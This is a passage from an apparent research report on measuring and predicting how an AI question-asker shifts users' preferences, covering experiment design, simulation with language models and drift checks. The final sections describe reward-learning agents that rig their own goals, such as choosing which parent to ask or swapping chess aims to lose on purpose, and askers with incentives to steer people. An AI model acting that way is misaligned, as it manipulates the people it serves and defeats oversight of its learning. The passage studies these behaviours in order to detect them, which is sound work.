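$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in each group. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the question has no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $d$.

| Effect to detect | Where an effect of this size appeared | People per group |
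|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Conversations with a chatbot (Rahman and colleagues) | 100 |
| 0.24 | Question-behaviour effect (Wood and colleagues) | 280 |
| 0.15 | The same, after the correction for missing studies | 710 |
| 0.06 | Question-behaviour effect on health (Miles and colleagues) | 4,400 |

Halving the effect that an experiment must detect quadruples the number of participants it needs. A designer who wanted to test 20 questions against one shared comparison group, each for an influence of 0.06, would need about 92,000 participants. If none of the questions had any influence, she should still expect one false positive among the 20 at the 5% significance level. A company with millions of users could run such an experiment, but most researchers could not, and even the company could not test every question that a language model might write.

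### Measuring preferences beforehand

An experimenter needs fewer people if she also measures their preferences before asking the tested question. Taking the earlier score into account removes much of the variation between people that has nothing to do with the question. If earlier and later scores correlate at $r$, this multiplies the required number of people by about $1 - r^2$, so a correlation of 0.7 reduces 100 people per group to 51. Rahman and colleagues used this method with 50 people per group and could reliably detect a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations. With a single measurement at the end, the difference would have had to be about 0.57.

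An earlier measurement can also reveal some changes that cancel out in the overall average. Suppose people who leaned towards privacy at the start end with an average weight of 75 if they heard the question and 70 if they didn't, while those who leaned towards convenience end at 25 and 30. The overall average is 50 either way, but the question has pushed the two camps apart. Noise in the first measurement doesn't produce this pattern, because it affects people who heard the question and people who didn't in the same way.

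Measuring a preference usually means asking about it, so the first measurement, or pretest, might itself change people's preferences or change how they respond to the tested question. The Solomon four-group design can detect both effects. It separately randomises who takes the pretest and who is asked the tested question, which is the treatment. Everyone takes the final measurement.

Write $Y$ for a group's average at the end, with the first subscript showing whether the group heard the tested question (1) or not (0), and the second whether it took the pretest. The influence of the tested question on people without a pretest is $Y_{10} - Y_{00}$. The influence of the pretest alone is $Y_{01} - Y_{00}$, which is a useful number because the pretest is itself a question. The interaction is

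$$(Y_{11} - Y_{01}) - (Y_{10} - Y_{00})$$

It shows how much the pretest changes the tested question's influence. If it is zero, the influence measured in an ordinary experiment with a pretest also holds for people who never took one.

McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011), in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, found ten trials of this kind outside laboratories. Two show what an interaction might look like. In one, health educators visited Cherokee women to encourage cervical cancer screening. In the other, Norwegian students trained to teach their peers about sex.

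| Outcome | Group | Pretest | No pretest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended screening | Visited | 71% | 76% |
| | Not visited | 65% | 63% |
| Used a condom at most recent intercourse | Trained | 70% | 43% |
| | Not trained | 51% | 52% |

The visits appear to have raised attendance by 6 points among women who were first interviewed about their health, and by 13 points among those who weren't. The training appears to have worked only for students who had filled in a questionnaire beforehand, perhaps because the questionnaire made them reflect on their own behaviour. So a pretest could either weaken or strengthen the effect of the intervention that follows it.

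Both results are weak. The interaction in the screening trial was not statistically significant. The one in the Norwegian trial came from 403 students who had already had sex, with only 49 in the smallest group, and it had faded by twelve months. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there were too few good trials to say whether pretests bias results.

An interaction is also hard to detect. It combines four averages instead of two, so each group needs about $32/d^2$ people. Detecting an interaction of 0.4 takes 200 people in each of four groups, or 800 in all, while a two-group experiment needs a total of 200 to detect an effect of the same size. Researchers often test the interaction first and, if it isn't significant, combine the evidence from groups with and without a pretest, as in *Testing an HPV Vaccine Decision Aid for 27- to 45-Year-Old Adults*. In a small trial, that procedure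 will often miss a real interaction.

*Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021) recommends the Solomon design only when several warning signs suggest that measurement will distort the result. It also suggests a large, simple trial with no pretest, which relies on its sample size to make the groups alike. That is probably the better choice for an asker with many users.

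### Randomising every turn

A dialogue contains many questions, but an experiment that randomises only one of them measures only that question's influence. A micro-randomised trial randomises each person repeatedly. Health researchers developed the design to test whether prompts from phone apps help at the moment they arrive. An asker could use it by choosing at random, at every turn, between a neutral and a more pointed wording, or between asking and moving on.

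The probabilities need not be equal, and they can depend on the dialogue so far, as long as the program records them. Let $A_{it}$ be 1 if person $i$ gets the tested kind of question at turn $t$ and 0 otherwise, let $p_{it}$ be the probability of getting it, and let $Y_{it}$ be her preference afterwards. The average influence at that turn, across $n$ people, is then estimated by

$$\hat{I}_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{A_{it}\,Y_{it}}{p_{it}} - \frac{(1-A_{it})\,Y_{it}}{1-p_{it}}\right]$$

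Dividing by the probabilities corrects for the asker's tendency to give different wordings to different people. A program might give the pointed wording to 80% of people who have mentioned privacy and 20% of people who haven't. A plain comparison would then make the wording look influential simply because the people who heard it already cared more about privacy. The formula gives more weight to the rarer cases in each group, so that on average both groups have the same mix of people who have and haven't mentioned privacy.

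This can greatly reduce the number of participants needed. Detecting an effect of 0.24 takes two groups of 280, or 560 observations, which 56 people could supply by answering ten questions each. The actual number needed depends on how similar each person's observations are and how long each question's influence lasts. A pointed question at turn two may still be affecting a participant at turn five. Because turn five is also randomized, this adds noise to the comparison there but doesn't bias it.

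An asker built on a language model may never write the same question twice, so the experimenter has to randomise a feature of the question, such as whether it mentions a risk, and estimate that feature's average influence. The result applies to the kinds of dialogue that occurred in the trial, so pointed questions could have a different influence if the asker later starts using them at every turn.

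A more practical difficulty is that the experimenter needs to know the person's preference after each turn. Asking for it each time would increase the number of questions about privacy from ten to twenty. She could instead measure each person's preference once, after a random turn, but the 560 observations would then require 560 people again.

### When the final measurement is a question

Any experiment that ends by asking people what they want has a milder form of this problem. Asking both groups the same final question does not always cancel its influence. In the messaging case, a neutral question raises the weight on privacy from 50 to 55 by making the person think. If the final question, "How much does privacy matter to you?", makes people think in the same way, it will also raise the weight to 55 for those who heard no earlier question. Those who heard one will stay at 55 because they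 have already done that thinking. The experiment would find no influence, although the neutral question had raised the weight by 5 points before the measurement.

The difference between the groups can also overstate the tested question's influence. Someone who said ten minutes ago that privacy matters a lot may say so again to be consistent, whatever she now thinks. Only the group that heard the tested question has an earlier answer to repeat, so this repetition would inflate the difference. Asking the final question in different terms makes this less likely. Rahman and colleagues divided a 57-item questionnaire into three comparable parts, so that nobody rated the same item twice.

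The best remedy is to measure the outcome without asking about it. *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes*, a review of how health questionnaires affect the people who fill them in, recommends that a future trial observe its outcome without requiring any response. French and colleagues similarly suggest using records kept for other purposes. If the questions are about messaging apps, the experimenter could record which app a person installs and whether she still uses it a month later.

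In both reviews, the question-behaviour effect was at least as large with objective measures, such as medical records or observed behaviour, as with people's own reports. This answers the objection that the effect comes only from people giving consistent answers, since it should then disappear with objective measures.

Observed choices also have drawbacks. A person may install the app her friends use, whatever she thinks of its privacy. A choice between two apps also gives less information than a weight out of 100. Even if everyone above the middle of the scale installed the private app and everyone below it installed the other, the experiment would need about 57% more people to detect the same small shift. For an effect of 0.06, it would need about 6,900 people per group instead of 4,400.

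An experimenter who has to ask can at least test how much the result depends on how she asks. In *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging*, an experiment on beliefs about medicinal cannabis, half of the participants estimated the percentage of scientists who consider it effective for chronic pain, while the other half rated how far they agreed that scientists had reached a consensus. An influence that appears with both kinds of final question is less likely to be caused by either one, although the comparison won't reveal an effect that both questions share.

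She can also randomise when each person takes the final measurement. If some take it after a minute, others after a day and others after two weeks, and nobody takes it twice, she can see how quickly an influence fades without earlier measurements affecting later ones. Each delay needs its own pair of groups, so following an influence of 0.24 across three delays would take about 1,700 people.

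## Predicting a question's influence before asking it

An experiment can measure a question's influence only after many people have answered it. But an asker has to score candidate questions before asking any of them, and an asker built on a language model may have just written them. It therefore has to predict their influence. The prediction could come from a model of how preferences changed in past interactions, from the statistics of long questionnaires, or from a language model that simulates the person. Nobody appears to have tested any of these methods on single elicitation questions, so the evidence comes from related problems.

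### Learning how preferences move

A preference dynamics model predicts how a person's preferences change in response to what they are asked or shown. CoPref is one such model, and its designers wrote its rules by hand. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) instead learn the rules from records of behaviour. They study systems that repeatedly show a user a list of items, from which the user picks one.

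The method assumes that each user has an internal state, which is hidden because the records contain only the lists of items shown and the user's choices. At each step $t$, this state includes a preference vector $u_t$ and can also include what the user expects to see next. Each item $x$ is a vector of the same length, and the dot product $x \cdot u_t$ is its value to the user. The state changes after each list, and the change depends on which items were shown.

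To infer preferences from choices, the researchers assume a choice model, in which people usually pick what they value more:

$$P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta\, x \cdot u_t}$$

Here $s_t$ is the list, $P(s_t = x)$ is the share of its items that are like $x$, and $\beta$ is how consistently people follow their preferences. A neural network takes a user's history and outputs probabilities for the next preference. The choice model uses these to predict the next choice, and training adjusts the network until the predicted choices fit the ones people made.

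The trained network can then simulate a recommender that nobody has used yet:

1. The network predicts the user's preference from the history so far.
2. The new recommender picks a list.
3. The program draws a choice at random, using the probabilities from the choice model.
4. It adds the list and the choice to the history and starts again.

Averaging many runs gives the expected preferences under the new recommender. A variant first infers a user's initial preferences from her later choices, then simulates forward from them under a different recommender. This estimates what her preferences would have been, which a baseline requires.

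The researchers do not try to define bad changes. They name some "safe shifts" that they trust and penalise departures from them. One safe shift is no change at all, which they call a very crude proposal. The other is the "natural" course, which they approximate by the preferences a user would develop if the recommender chose at random. They measure the departure by

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

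This measure compares how much the user values the items she picked with how much she would have valued them if her preferences had followed the safe course. The gap is large if a recommender has led her to love something she would otherwise have disliked. It can be zero or negative even when her preferences have changed, so it is not strictly a distance.

### What the penalty costs

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real user's preferences directly. They designed the simulation so that users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which meant a recommender could raise engagement by moving users towards those preferences. They then trained recommenders by reinforcement learning, with and without the penalty. Some trained on the true preference dynamics and others on the dynamics the network had learned.

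The table gives the total value of the items each user picked, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs and calculated with the true dynamics.

| Preferences used to value the items | True dynamics, no penalty | True dynamics, penalty | Learned dynamics, no penalty | Learned dynamics, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's current ones (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Her initial ones | −0.08 | 6.21 | −1.24 | 5.61 |
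| Those of the natural course | −1.09 | 4.57 | −1.83 | 4.43 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 | 3.36 | 15.52 |

With the true dynamics, the penalty reduced engagement by 30%, which the paper calls slight, and raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. The penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum, so the rise shows that the training worked. It shows that users were better off only if the three rows deserve the equal weights the researchers gave them.

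The learned dynamics were good enough to train a recommender that did nearly as well, but they were less reliable for evaluating one. In practice a designer would also have to estimate the sums with the learned model, and its estimate for the unpenalised recommender in the fourth column was 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. Most of the error was in the departure from the natural course, which the model estimated at 5.01 when the true value was 6.40 + 1.83 = 8.23. For the penalised recommender, the estimate was 1.37 and the true departure was 1.05. The model still ranked the recommenders correctly, but it underestimated influence where influence was greatest, and for an asker underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating.

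### From recommendations to questions

Much of the method still applies if we replace the list with a question, the choice with an answer and the recommender with a questioning policy. The choice model becomes a model of how people answer, and the result depends heavily on it. Carroll and colleagues explain that inferring preferences seems too difficult without assuming a model of how people choose, and that even with one, different preferences can lead to the same predicted choices.

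Suppose half of people put privacy ahead of convenience before being asked a pointed question, and 60% answer "privacy" to it. If answers match preferences 80% of the time, 67% of people now put privacy first, so the question has raised the share by 17 points. If answers match 95% of the time, the share is 61%, a rise of 11 points. The wording may instead have changed nobody's preference and only doubled the chance that someone who puts convenience first answers "privacy", from 20% to 40%.

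Carroll and colleagues suggest choosing between choice models by how well they predict behaviour, which worked in their simulation. That method would not work here, because all three explanations predict the same 60%. Asking a neutral question afterwards would help, because the answer should still reflect a changed preference but not the first question's wording, unless people repeat their first answer to be consistent.

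The records would also need more variety than most askers produce. In the simulation, the researchers recorded 10,000 histories and used most of them to train the network. Half of the 10,000 came from a recommender that picked lists at random, and the other half came mostly from one that showed an even mix of everything. The network could therefore learn what happens on something close to the natural course. An asker that always asks its highest-scoring question would have few records of other questions, and would have to choose some questions at random to get them.

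The method's penalty and baseline need replacing when it is applied to questions. A question gives the person nothing to consume, so the penalty could use the distance between her predicted preferences with and without the question, or the value of the recommendation that follows. The baseline can be asking no question instead of using a random recommender, so the asker's records should include turns without a question.

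### Weights that drift during a questionnaire

Market researchers have studied moving preferences for longer, because the movement spoils their measurements. In conjoint analysis, people rate invented products, and the researcher works out from the ratings how much weight each feature carries. DeSarbo, Lehmann and Hollman (2004), in *Modeling Dynamic Effects in Repeated-Measures Experiments Involving Preference/Choice*, had 162 students rate 27 imaginary apartments that differed in ten features. They then looked for a point $S$ at which the weights changed:

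$$y_t = \begin{cases} x_t \cdot \beta_1 + \varepsilon_t & t \le S \\ x_t \cdot \beta_2 + \varepsilon_t & t > S \end{cases}$$

The rating of the apartment in position $t$ is $y_t$, its features are $x_t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. The researchers tried every possible $S$ and kept the one that left the least variation unexplained. An extra break always improves the fit because it adds parameters, so they accepted one only if the improvement outweighed a penalty for those parameters. They found one break, after the eighth apartment.

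| Feature | Weight, apartments 1–8 | Weight, apartments 9–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.75 | 6.73 |
| Rent | −5.10 | −5.67 |
| Size | 6.71 | 4.44 |
| Cleanliness | 4.49 | 3.74 |
| Notice before inspections | 1.63 | 0.34 |

The change in weights implies that students went from preferring a cheap, unsafe apartment to preferring an expensive, safe one.

The model has to pool all the students to separate this drift from noise, because the weights explain only about a fifth of the variation in ratings. The researchers also rotated the order so that each apartment appeared equally often in every position. The early and late ratings therefore cover the same apartments, and a difference between them cannot come from which apartments the students saw first. The evidence for a break is still weaker than its significance level (p < 0.01) suggests, because the researchers used the same data to find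 the break and to test it. Three extra apartments provided a separate check. For students who rated them last, the later weights predicted the ratings a little better than the early ones (an average error of 16.8 against 17.5). For students who rated them first, the early weights were only barely better.

A single set of weights for everyone can hide differences in how people's weights change. Liechty, Fong and DeSarbo (2005), in *Dynamic Models Incorporating Individual Heterogeneity*, give each person a separate set of changing weights that vary around a shared group trend. They tested the model on simulated people and found that rotating the question order matters for estimating changing weights.

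Some of the simulated people tired and became erratic, others learned and became more consistent, and others stopped caring about a feature. As Liechty and colleagues describe the simulation, these changes depended on chance and on how far through the task the person was, never on which product she had just rated. DeSarbo and colleagues could not separate learning from fatigue or simplification in their real data. An asker could learn from such models that people's first eight answers may not reflect their later priorities, but not which of the eight questions to avoid.

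A natural extension, which goes beyond both papers, gives each question its own effect:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + m_t + g(q_t) + \eta_t$$

Here $m_t$ is the drift that would happen at that point whatever the question, $g(q_t)$ is the influence of the question asked, and $\eta_t$ is noise. If everyone gets the same questions in the same order, $m_t$ and $g(q_t)$ always occur together, and more data cannot separate them. Randomizing the order makes it possible to tell whether one question moves people more than another. But adding the same amount to every $g$ and subtracting it from every $m$ leaves all the predictions unchanged, so measuring how much a question moves people compared with asking nothing also requires some turns without a question.

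### Simulating the person

A language model can make a prediction without any records of past dialogues. The asker describes the person to the model and has it predict her later choice twice, once for a dialogue that includes the question and once for a dialogue without it:

$$\hat I(q) = f(\text{person},\ \text{dialogue with } q) - f(\text{person},\ \text{dialogue without } q)$$

Here $f$ could be the predicted probability that she picks the private app. Researchers call such simulated people digital twins and have tested how well they match the people they simulate.

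In one of the best-known results, described in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins built from interviews and surveys reached 86% of the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers to a general social survey. Twins given only a person's demographics reached 74%, so most of that accuracy came from demographics. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins given a full record of someone's earlier answers were barely more accurate (0.748) than twins given demographics alone (0.746), while random guessing had an accuracy of 0.629.

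Choices that depend on a person's values are even harder to predict. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a language model interview 46 adults for an hour, adapting its follow-up questions to their answers. The participants then answered 25 questions about everyday dilemmas. GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of the answers correctly from the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Always guessing the majority's answer gave 40.7%. A second model audited the wrong predictions and found that in 85% of them, nothing in the transcript pointed to the person's actual choice. An asker in this position could not predict what the person would prefer if the question were never asked, and would find it even harder to predict what they would prefer after being asked.

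Training on behavioural data helps a model predict people's answers. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and the results of published experiments. Across 29 subjects it predicted 50.4% of individual answers, compared with 39.3–41.8% for leading general-purpose models. This tests whether some of a person's answers predict her others, but not whether the model can predict how being asked one question changes the next answer.

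### Predicting a change instead of an answer

A question's predicted influence is the difference between the answers a model predicts with and without the question. Predicting the answers accurately is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting influence. If a model overestimates the weight everyone gives privacy by 20 points in both cases, the errors cancel and it predicts the influence perfectly. But errors in opposite directions add up, so a model that is never wrong by more than 3 points can miss an influence of 5 points entirely.

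Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that how accurately language models predicted people's answers was only weakly related to how accurately they predicted a message's effect on those answers. They used data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages about climate change or none. Three language models predicted each person's beliefs, support for policies and willingness to act, on scales from 0 to 100. Their predictions for individuals were off by an average of 24 to 26 points, about the same as those of simple regressions. Their predictions of the messages' effects were off by an average of about 9 points, twice the regressions' error. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.10.

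Adding the answers of similar people to the models' input improved their predictions for individuals but worsened their estimates of the effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. The models were small and old by current standards, so newer ones may do better. Even so, a designer who picks a simulator because it predicts people's answers well may pick a poor predictor of influence.

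The errors can also fail to cancel if an asker takes a person's real answer after a question and simulates only the answer she would have given without it. Any general tendency of the model to predict too many or too few acceptances then goes straight into the estimate. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) tested this shortcut with GPT-5.4 on two experiments about opt-in and opt-out wording, each with 600 people. In the one on green energy, the wording changed the share who accepted by 25 percentage points, but the shortcut estimated a 20-point change in the opposite direction. In the one on organ donation, the measured effect was 4 points, which could be chance, and the shortcut estimated 28 points in the opposite direction. An asker should therefore simulate both answers.

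Simulating both sides has worked well for ranking experiments. In *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, including in studies still unpublished when the model's training data ended, and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. But the model overestimated effect sizes, and the correlations were lower in a second set of 15 very large studies.

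An asker faces a harder version of this task, because the questions it chooses between are often different wordings of one question. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. The researchers recorded the views of 391 people on three subjects, such as a universal basic income, before and after each person read three online comments. Six language models then simulated every participant. When the models had the person's real starting view, five of the six showed no consistent bias, though their predictions of the final view were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. When they had to guess the starting view from demographics and personality, all six failed. They also changed their simulated views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts.

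The researchers randomly gave half of the participants a reversed version of each statement. After people read the comments, their support for a basic income fell by about the same amount under either version (0.43 and 0.36 points). Gemini 3 Flash predicted a fall of 0.54 under one version and almost none under the other. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier research in which models also reacted to wording changes that do not affect people. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites another case, in which simulated readers overstated the effect of rewriting a headline. An asker that relied on such a simulator would penalise harmless wordings.

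Ye and colleagues tested Chiron on 25 effects from studies it had not trained on. Its estimates were wrong by 0.224 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for general-purpose models. The gap is partly because general-purpose models simulate people who are too alike, which inflates any effect measured in standard deviations. Chiron's error is still almost as large as the higher estimate of the average question-behaviour effect (0.24) and nearly four times the lower one (0.06). Its errors may be smaller for small effects, but a simulator still seems more useful today for spotting a strongly influential question than for choosing between two mild ones.

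### Classifying the wording

A wording classifier takes less compute because it labels each question as leading or neutral from the text alone, without simulating a respondent. It can check a hundred candidates almost instantly and should label "wouldn't you feel safer with a private app?" as leading. An asker could use it to discard the worst candidates before running a slower simulation.

It would probably pass "Which of your messages would you least like a stranger to read?", which moved the person in the earlier example by the same 15 points. It would also pass a one-sided series of fair questions, because the slant comes from which questions are chosen. It also misses the effects of question order. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll about whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest, in which half the respondents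 were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. The order affected the answers, although the wording was the same in both halves.

A classifier also makes the opposite mistake, since it may flag a loaded question that has no effect on someone with firm views. To use its label in a score, a designer would have to turn the label into an amount by measuring how much questions with that label change people's preferences on average.

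### Checking predictions against randomised data

A designer can check the estimates from any method by randomly assigning who hears each question in a sample, then comparing the measured influences with the predictions. The sample should include questions the asker would actually choose, because the asker is most likely to have underestimated their influence. It should exclude questions used to train the predictor.

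Noise in the experiments limits how closely predicted influences can match measured ones. Suppose the true influences of 40 questions vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the designer tests each question on 500 people, with another 500 for comparison. Chance then gives each measured influence a standard error of 0.063. Even perfect predictions would correlate with the measurements at only about 0.62, and the test would take 40,000 people. A fair test also compares the predictor with the simplest alternative, which assigns every question the same average influence.

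The designer can then fit a line, measured influence = $a + b$ × predicted influence. A slope $b$ below 1 means the predicted differences between questions are too large, as GPT-4's were for survey experiments. The designer can easily correct this by shrinking the predictions. If the slope is close to zero, the predictor cannot rank the questions, and the designer should use the average instead.

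Training on experiments may improve the predictor. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, and it made better predictions in studies outside its training data. A company could train a predictor in the same way on its own randomised questions.

Predictions can also make an experiment more precise without biasing it. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* recommends treating them like an earlier measurement of each person's preference. The predictions account for some of the differences between people, while the estimate of the effect comes from random assignment. In the green-energy experiment, this method gave the correct effect of 25 points and made 600 people as informative as about 695 would be without predictions. In the organ-donation experiment,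 where the predictions were poor, the gain was only 2%, but the method did no harm. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) offers software that helps researchers divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions.

A designer with no randomised data can still test whether the predictions change sensibly when the question changes. Li and Ji rewrote three of the climate messages to argue the opposite. The models' predictions for beliefs and policy support generally moved in the right direction, but those for action showed no consistent pattern. A designer could similarly rewrite a question that leads towards privacy so that it leads towards convenience. If the predicted influence does not change direction, the designer has reason to distrust it. Even if it does, the predicted size could still be wrong.

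## Detecting influence without a comparison group

Sometimes a designer has only records of past dialogues, in which the asker never randomized its questions. The designer might still detect influence using two ideas from other fields, by checking whether the asker's beliefs drift in a predictable direction and by measuring how well each speaker's words predict the other's.

### A child who chooses which parent to ask

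*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies AI systems that learn their goal while already pursuing it. Such a system can gain by steering its own learning towards a goal that is easy to satisfy. In the paper's example, a child who will become a banker or a doctor asks one parent which to be, and the answer becomes the child's goal. The child will collect 10 points if the goal is to be a banker and 1 if it is to be a doctor.

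Whether the child is really learning anything depends on how the parents would answer.

| How the parents would answer | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and both answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answer is a separate coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

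Learning is uninfluenceable if the right aim depends only on facts about the world, so that asking can reveal it but not change it. In symbols, the probability of an aim $R$ after a history $h$ of actions and observations must have the form

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

where $\mu$ runs over the ways the world might be. The history matters only as evidence about $\mu$.

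Learning is unriggable if the child's actions cannot change the average result it should expect. Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable, but the coin-toss case shows that unriggable learning can still be influenced. If the mother's coin lands on "banker" and the father's on "doctor", the child's career depends on which parent it asks, but the child can't tell in advance which parent would give which answer.

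Armstrong and colleagues trained a simple program on a version of this problem. The program moves around a grid, loses 0.1 points per move and can ask either parent on the way. They treated the mother's answer as the correct aim. When both parents would say "doctor", the program learned to ask neither. Its aim then stayed half banker and half doctor, so it went straight to the banker's money. This scored 4.9 points under the mixed aim but −0.1 under the correct one. In the coin-toss case, the program asked the father because he was closer. Its expected score was 5.2 points, but its score under the correct aim was 2.45.

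If an asker's reward depends on satisfying the preferences it records, it has an incentive to steer people towards what it already recommends, or to avoid questions whose answers would make its job harder. An asker rewarded only for information has no incentive to favour a particular answer, but if its score is based on how much its own uncertainty falls, it still has an incentive to make people's preferences more alike.

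### Why honest learning does not drift

An asker with an accurate model and a fixed preference to learn should expect its average belief to stay where it is, whichever question it asks. Bayes' rule shows why:

$$\sum_y p(y \mid q)\, p(\theta \mid y, q) = \sum_y p(y \mid \theta, q)\, p(\theta) = p(\theta)$$

The left side is the average of the beliefs the asker might hold after the answer. Substituting Bayes' rule cancels $p(y \mid q)$, and the probabilities of the possible answers then add up to one. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. Armstrong and colleagues show that the expected aim in any unriggable process is a martingale.

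In the messaging example, the neutral question moves the asker's belief that someone puts privacy first from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2. The two results are equally likely, so the average is still 0.5.

The leading question breaks this pattern if the asker assumes that preferences are fixed. The asker expects half of people to answer "privacy", but 63.5% do, because the question has led some of them to prefer it. The asker's belief that a person prefers privacy rises to 0.95 after "privacy" and falls to 0.05 after "convenience", so over many people it averages 0.62 instead of the initial 0.5. About 100 dialogues would give an 80% chance of detecting this drift of 12 percentage points, with no comparison group. Nobody appears to have used this check to detect influence on answerers, but the calculation suggests that it could warn of influence with little effort.

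He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn the property into a test of how language models reason. They fit the line

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b + \varepsilon$$

where $b$ is a belief before some reasoning, $\Delta b$ is the change afterwards and $\varepsilon$ is the error. Their score is the slope $\beta_1$, which should be zero. A positive slope means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean.

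A designer should check the average change as well as the slope. If every dialogue starts at 0.5, there is no slope to estimate, and the leading question shows up only in the average.

The slope can also reveal that people are repeating themselves. After one "privacy" answer to a neutral question, the asker's belief is 0.8. A second question should leave it at 0.8 on average, but if people always repeat their first answer, the belief will rise to 0.94 every time. The check would detect this, but it could not show whether the first question had changed people's preferences or they were only being consistent.

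Another test is whether beliefs move too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) prove in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that when someone updates by Bayes' rule, the expected movement of their beliefs equals the expected fall in their uncertainty. For a belief $p$ between two options, movement is the sum of the squared changes in $p$, and uncertainty is $p(1-p)$. If the belief goes from 0.5 to 0.8, movement is 0.09 and uncertainty also falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. If the next answer takes the belief back to 0.5, total movement is 0.18 and the net fall in uncertainty is zero.

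This sometimes happens by chance. If it happens in most dialogues, people's preferences may be changing back and forth. But the test cannot detect a leading question that comes first, because movement from even odds always equals the fall in uncertainty.

### False alarms

The martingale check needs no comparison group because it uses the asker's prior instead. A wrong prior can therefore look the same as influence. Suppose that 65% of people already put privacy first, and that the question changes nobody's preference and gets answers that are 95% accurate. Then 63.5% of people will answer "privacy", just as they did when the question converted some of them. An asker that started at even odds would see the same 12-point drift.

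The designer could tell these cases apart by asking other people the neutral question, as a comparison group. If the prior were wrong, 59% of them would answer "privacy", and if the leading question had converted people, 50% would.

Drift also occurs when the asker misjudges how reliable answers are. Suppose an asker believes that answers to a neutral question are 95% accurate when they are really 80% accurate. One "privacy" answer raises its belief to 0.95, which is too high. After a second question, its belief will average 0.84, even though nobody's preference has changed.

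Language models' stated beliefs drift even when no one is answering questions. He et al. had six models reason about forecasts, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. When a single model reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts and 0.10 for opinions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may drift less. But *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) points out that nothing in a language model's design enforces the martingale property, so a model can satisfy it only approximately. A designer who lets a language model state its own beliefs should first measure how much they drift when no one is answering.

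Stated beliefs also contain noise. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies both tests to AI agents and notes that random error inflates the measured movement at every step. It also distorts the slope, because a belief recorded too high will probably be lower next time (regression to the mean). An asker that calculates its beliefs with explicit arithmetic avoids this noise, though its prior can still be wrong.

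### Influence that the check misses

Armstrong and colleagues also show that a process can pass the check while its outcome is reversed. In their example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game. Normally the agent aims to win with whichever colour it gets. Before the toss, it can swap the aims, so that it wants black to win if it plays white, and white to win if it plays black. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is 50% whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. Yet the agent will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

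A question that reversed everyone's preference between privacy and convenience would pass too, because half of people would still put privacy first.

The check can also miss influence that the asker knows about. Suppose the asker knows that the leading question converts 30% of convenience-first people, and wants to learn what each person preferred beforehand. It gives the answer "privacy" less weight, so its belief rises only to 0.75, and it falls to 0.07 after "convenience". These beliefs average 0.5 over the answers people actually give, which matches the asker's starting belief. The check therefore finds no drift, although the question still changes the preferences of 15% of people. Drift is a sign only of influence that the asker has failed to allow for.

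An asker that can predict its own influence could run a more direct test before it speaks. It could calculate what share of people would put privacy first after each candidate question. If the shares differ, as 65% and 50% do here, the asker can influence people's preferences by choosing which question to ask. The test is reliable only to the extent that the asker's preference dynamics model is accurate.

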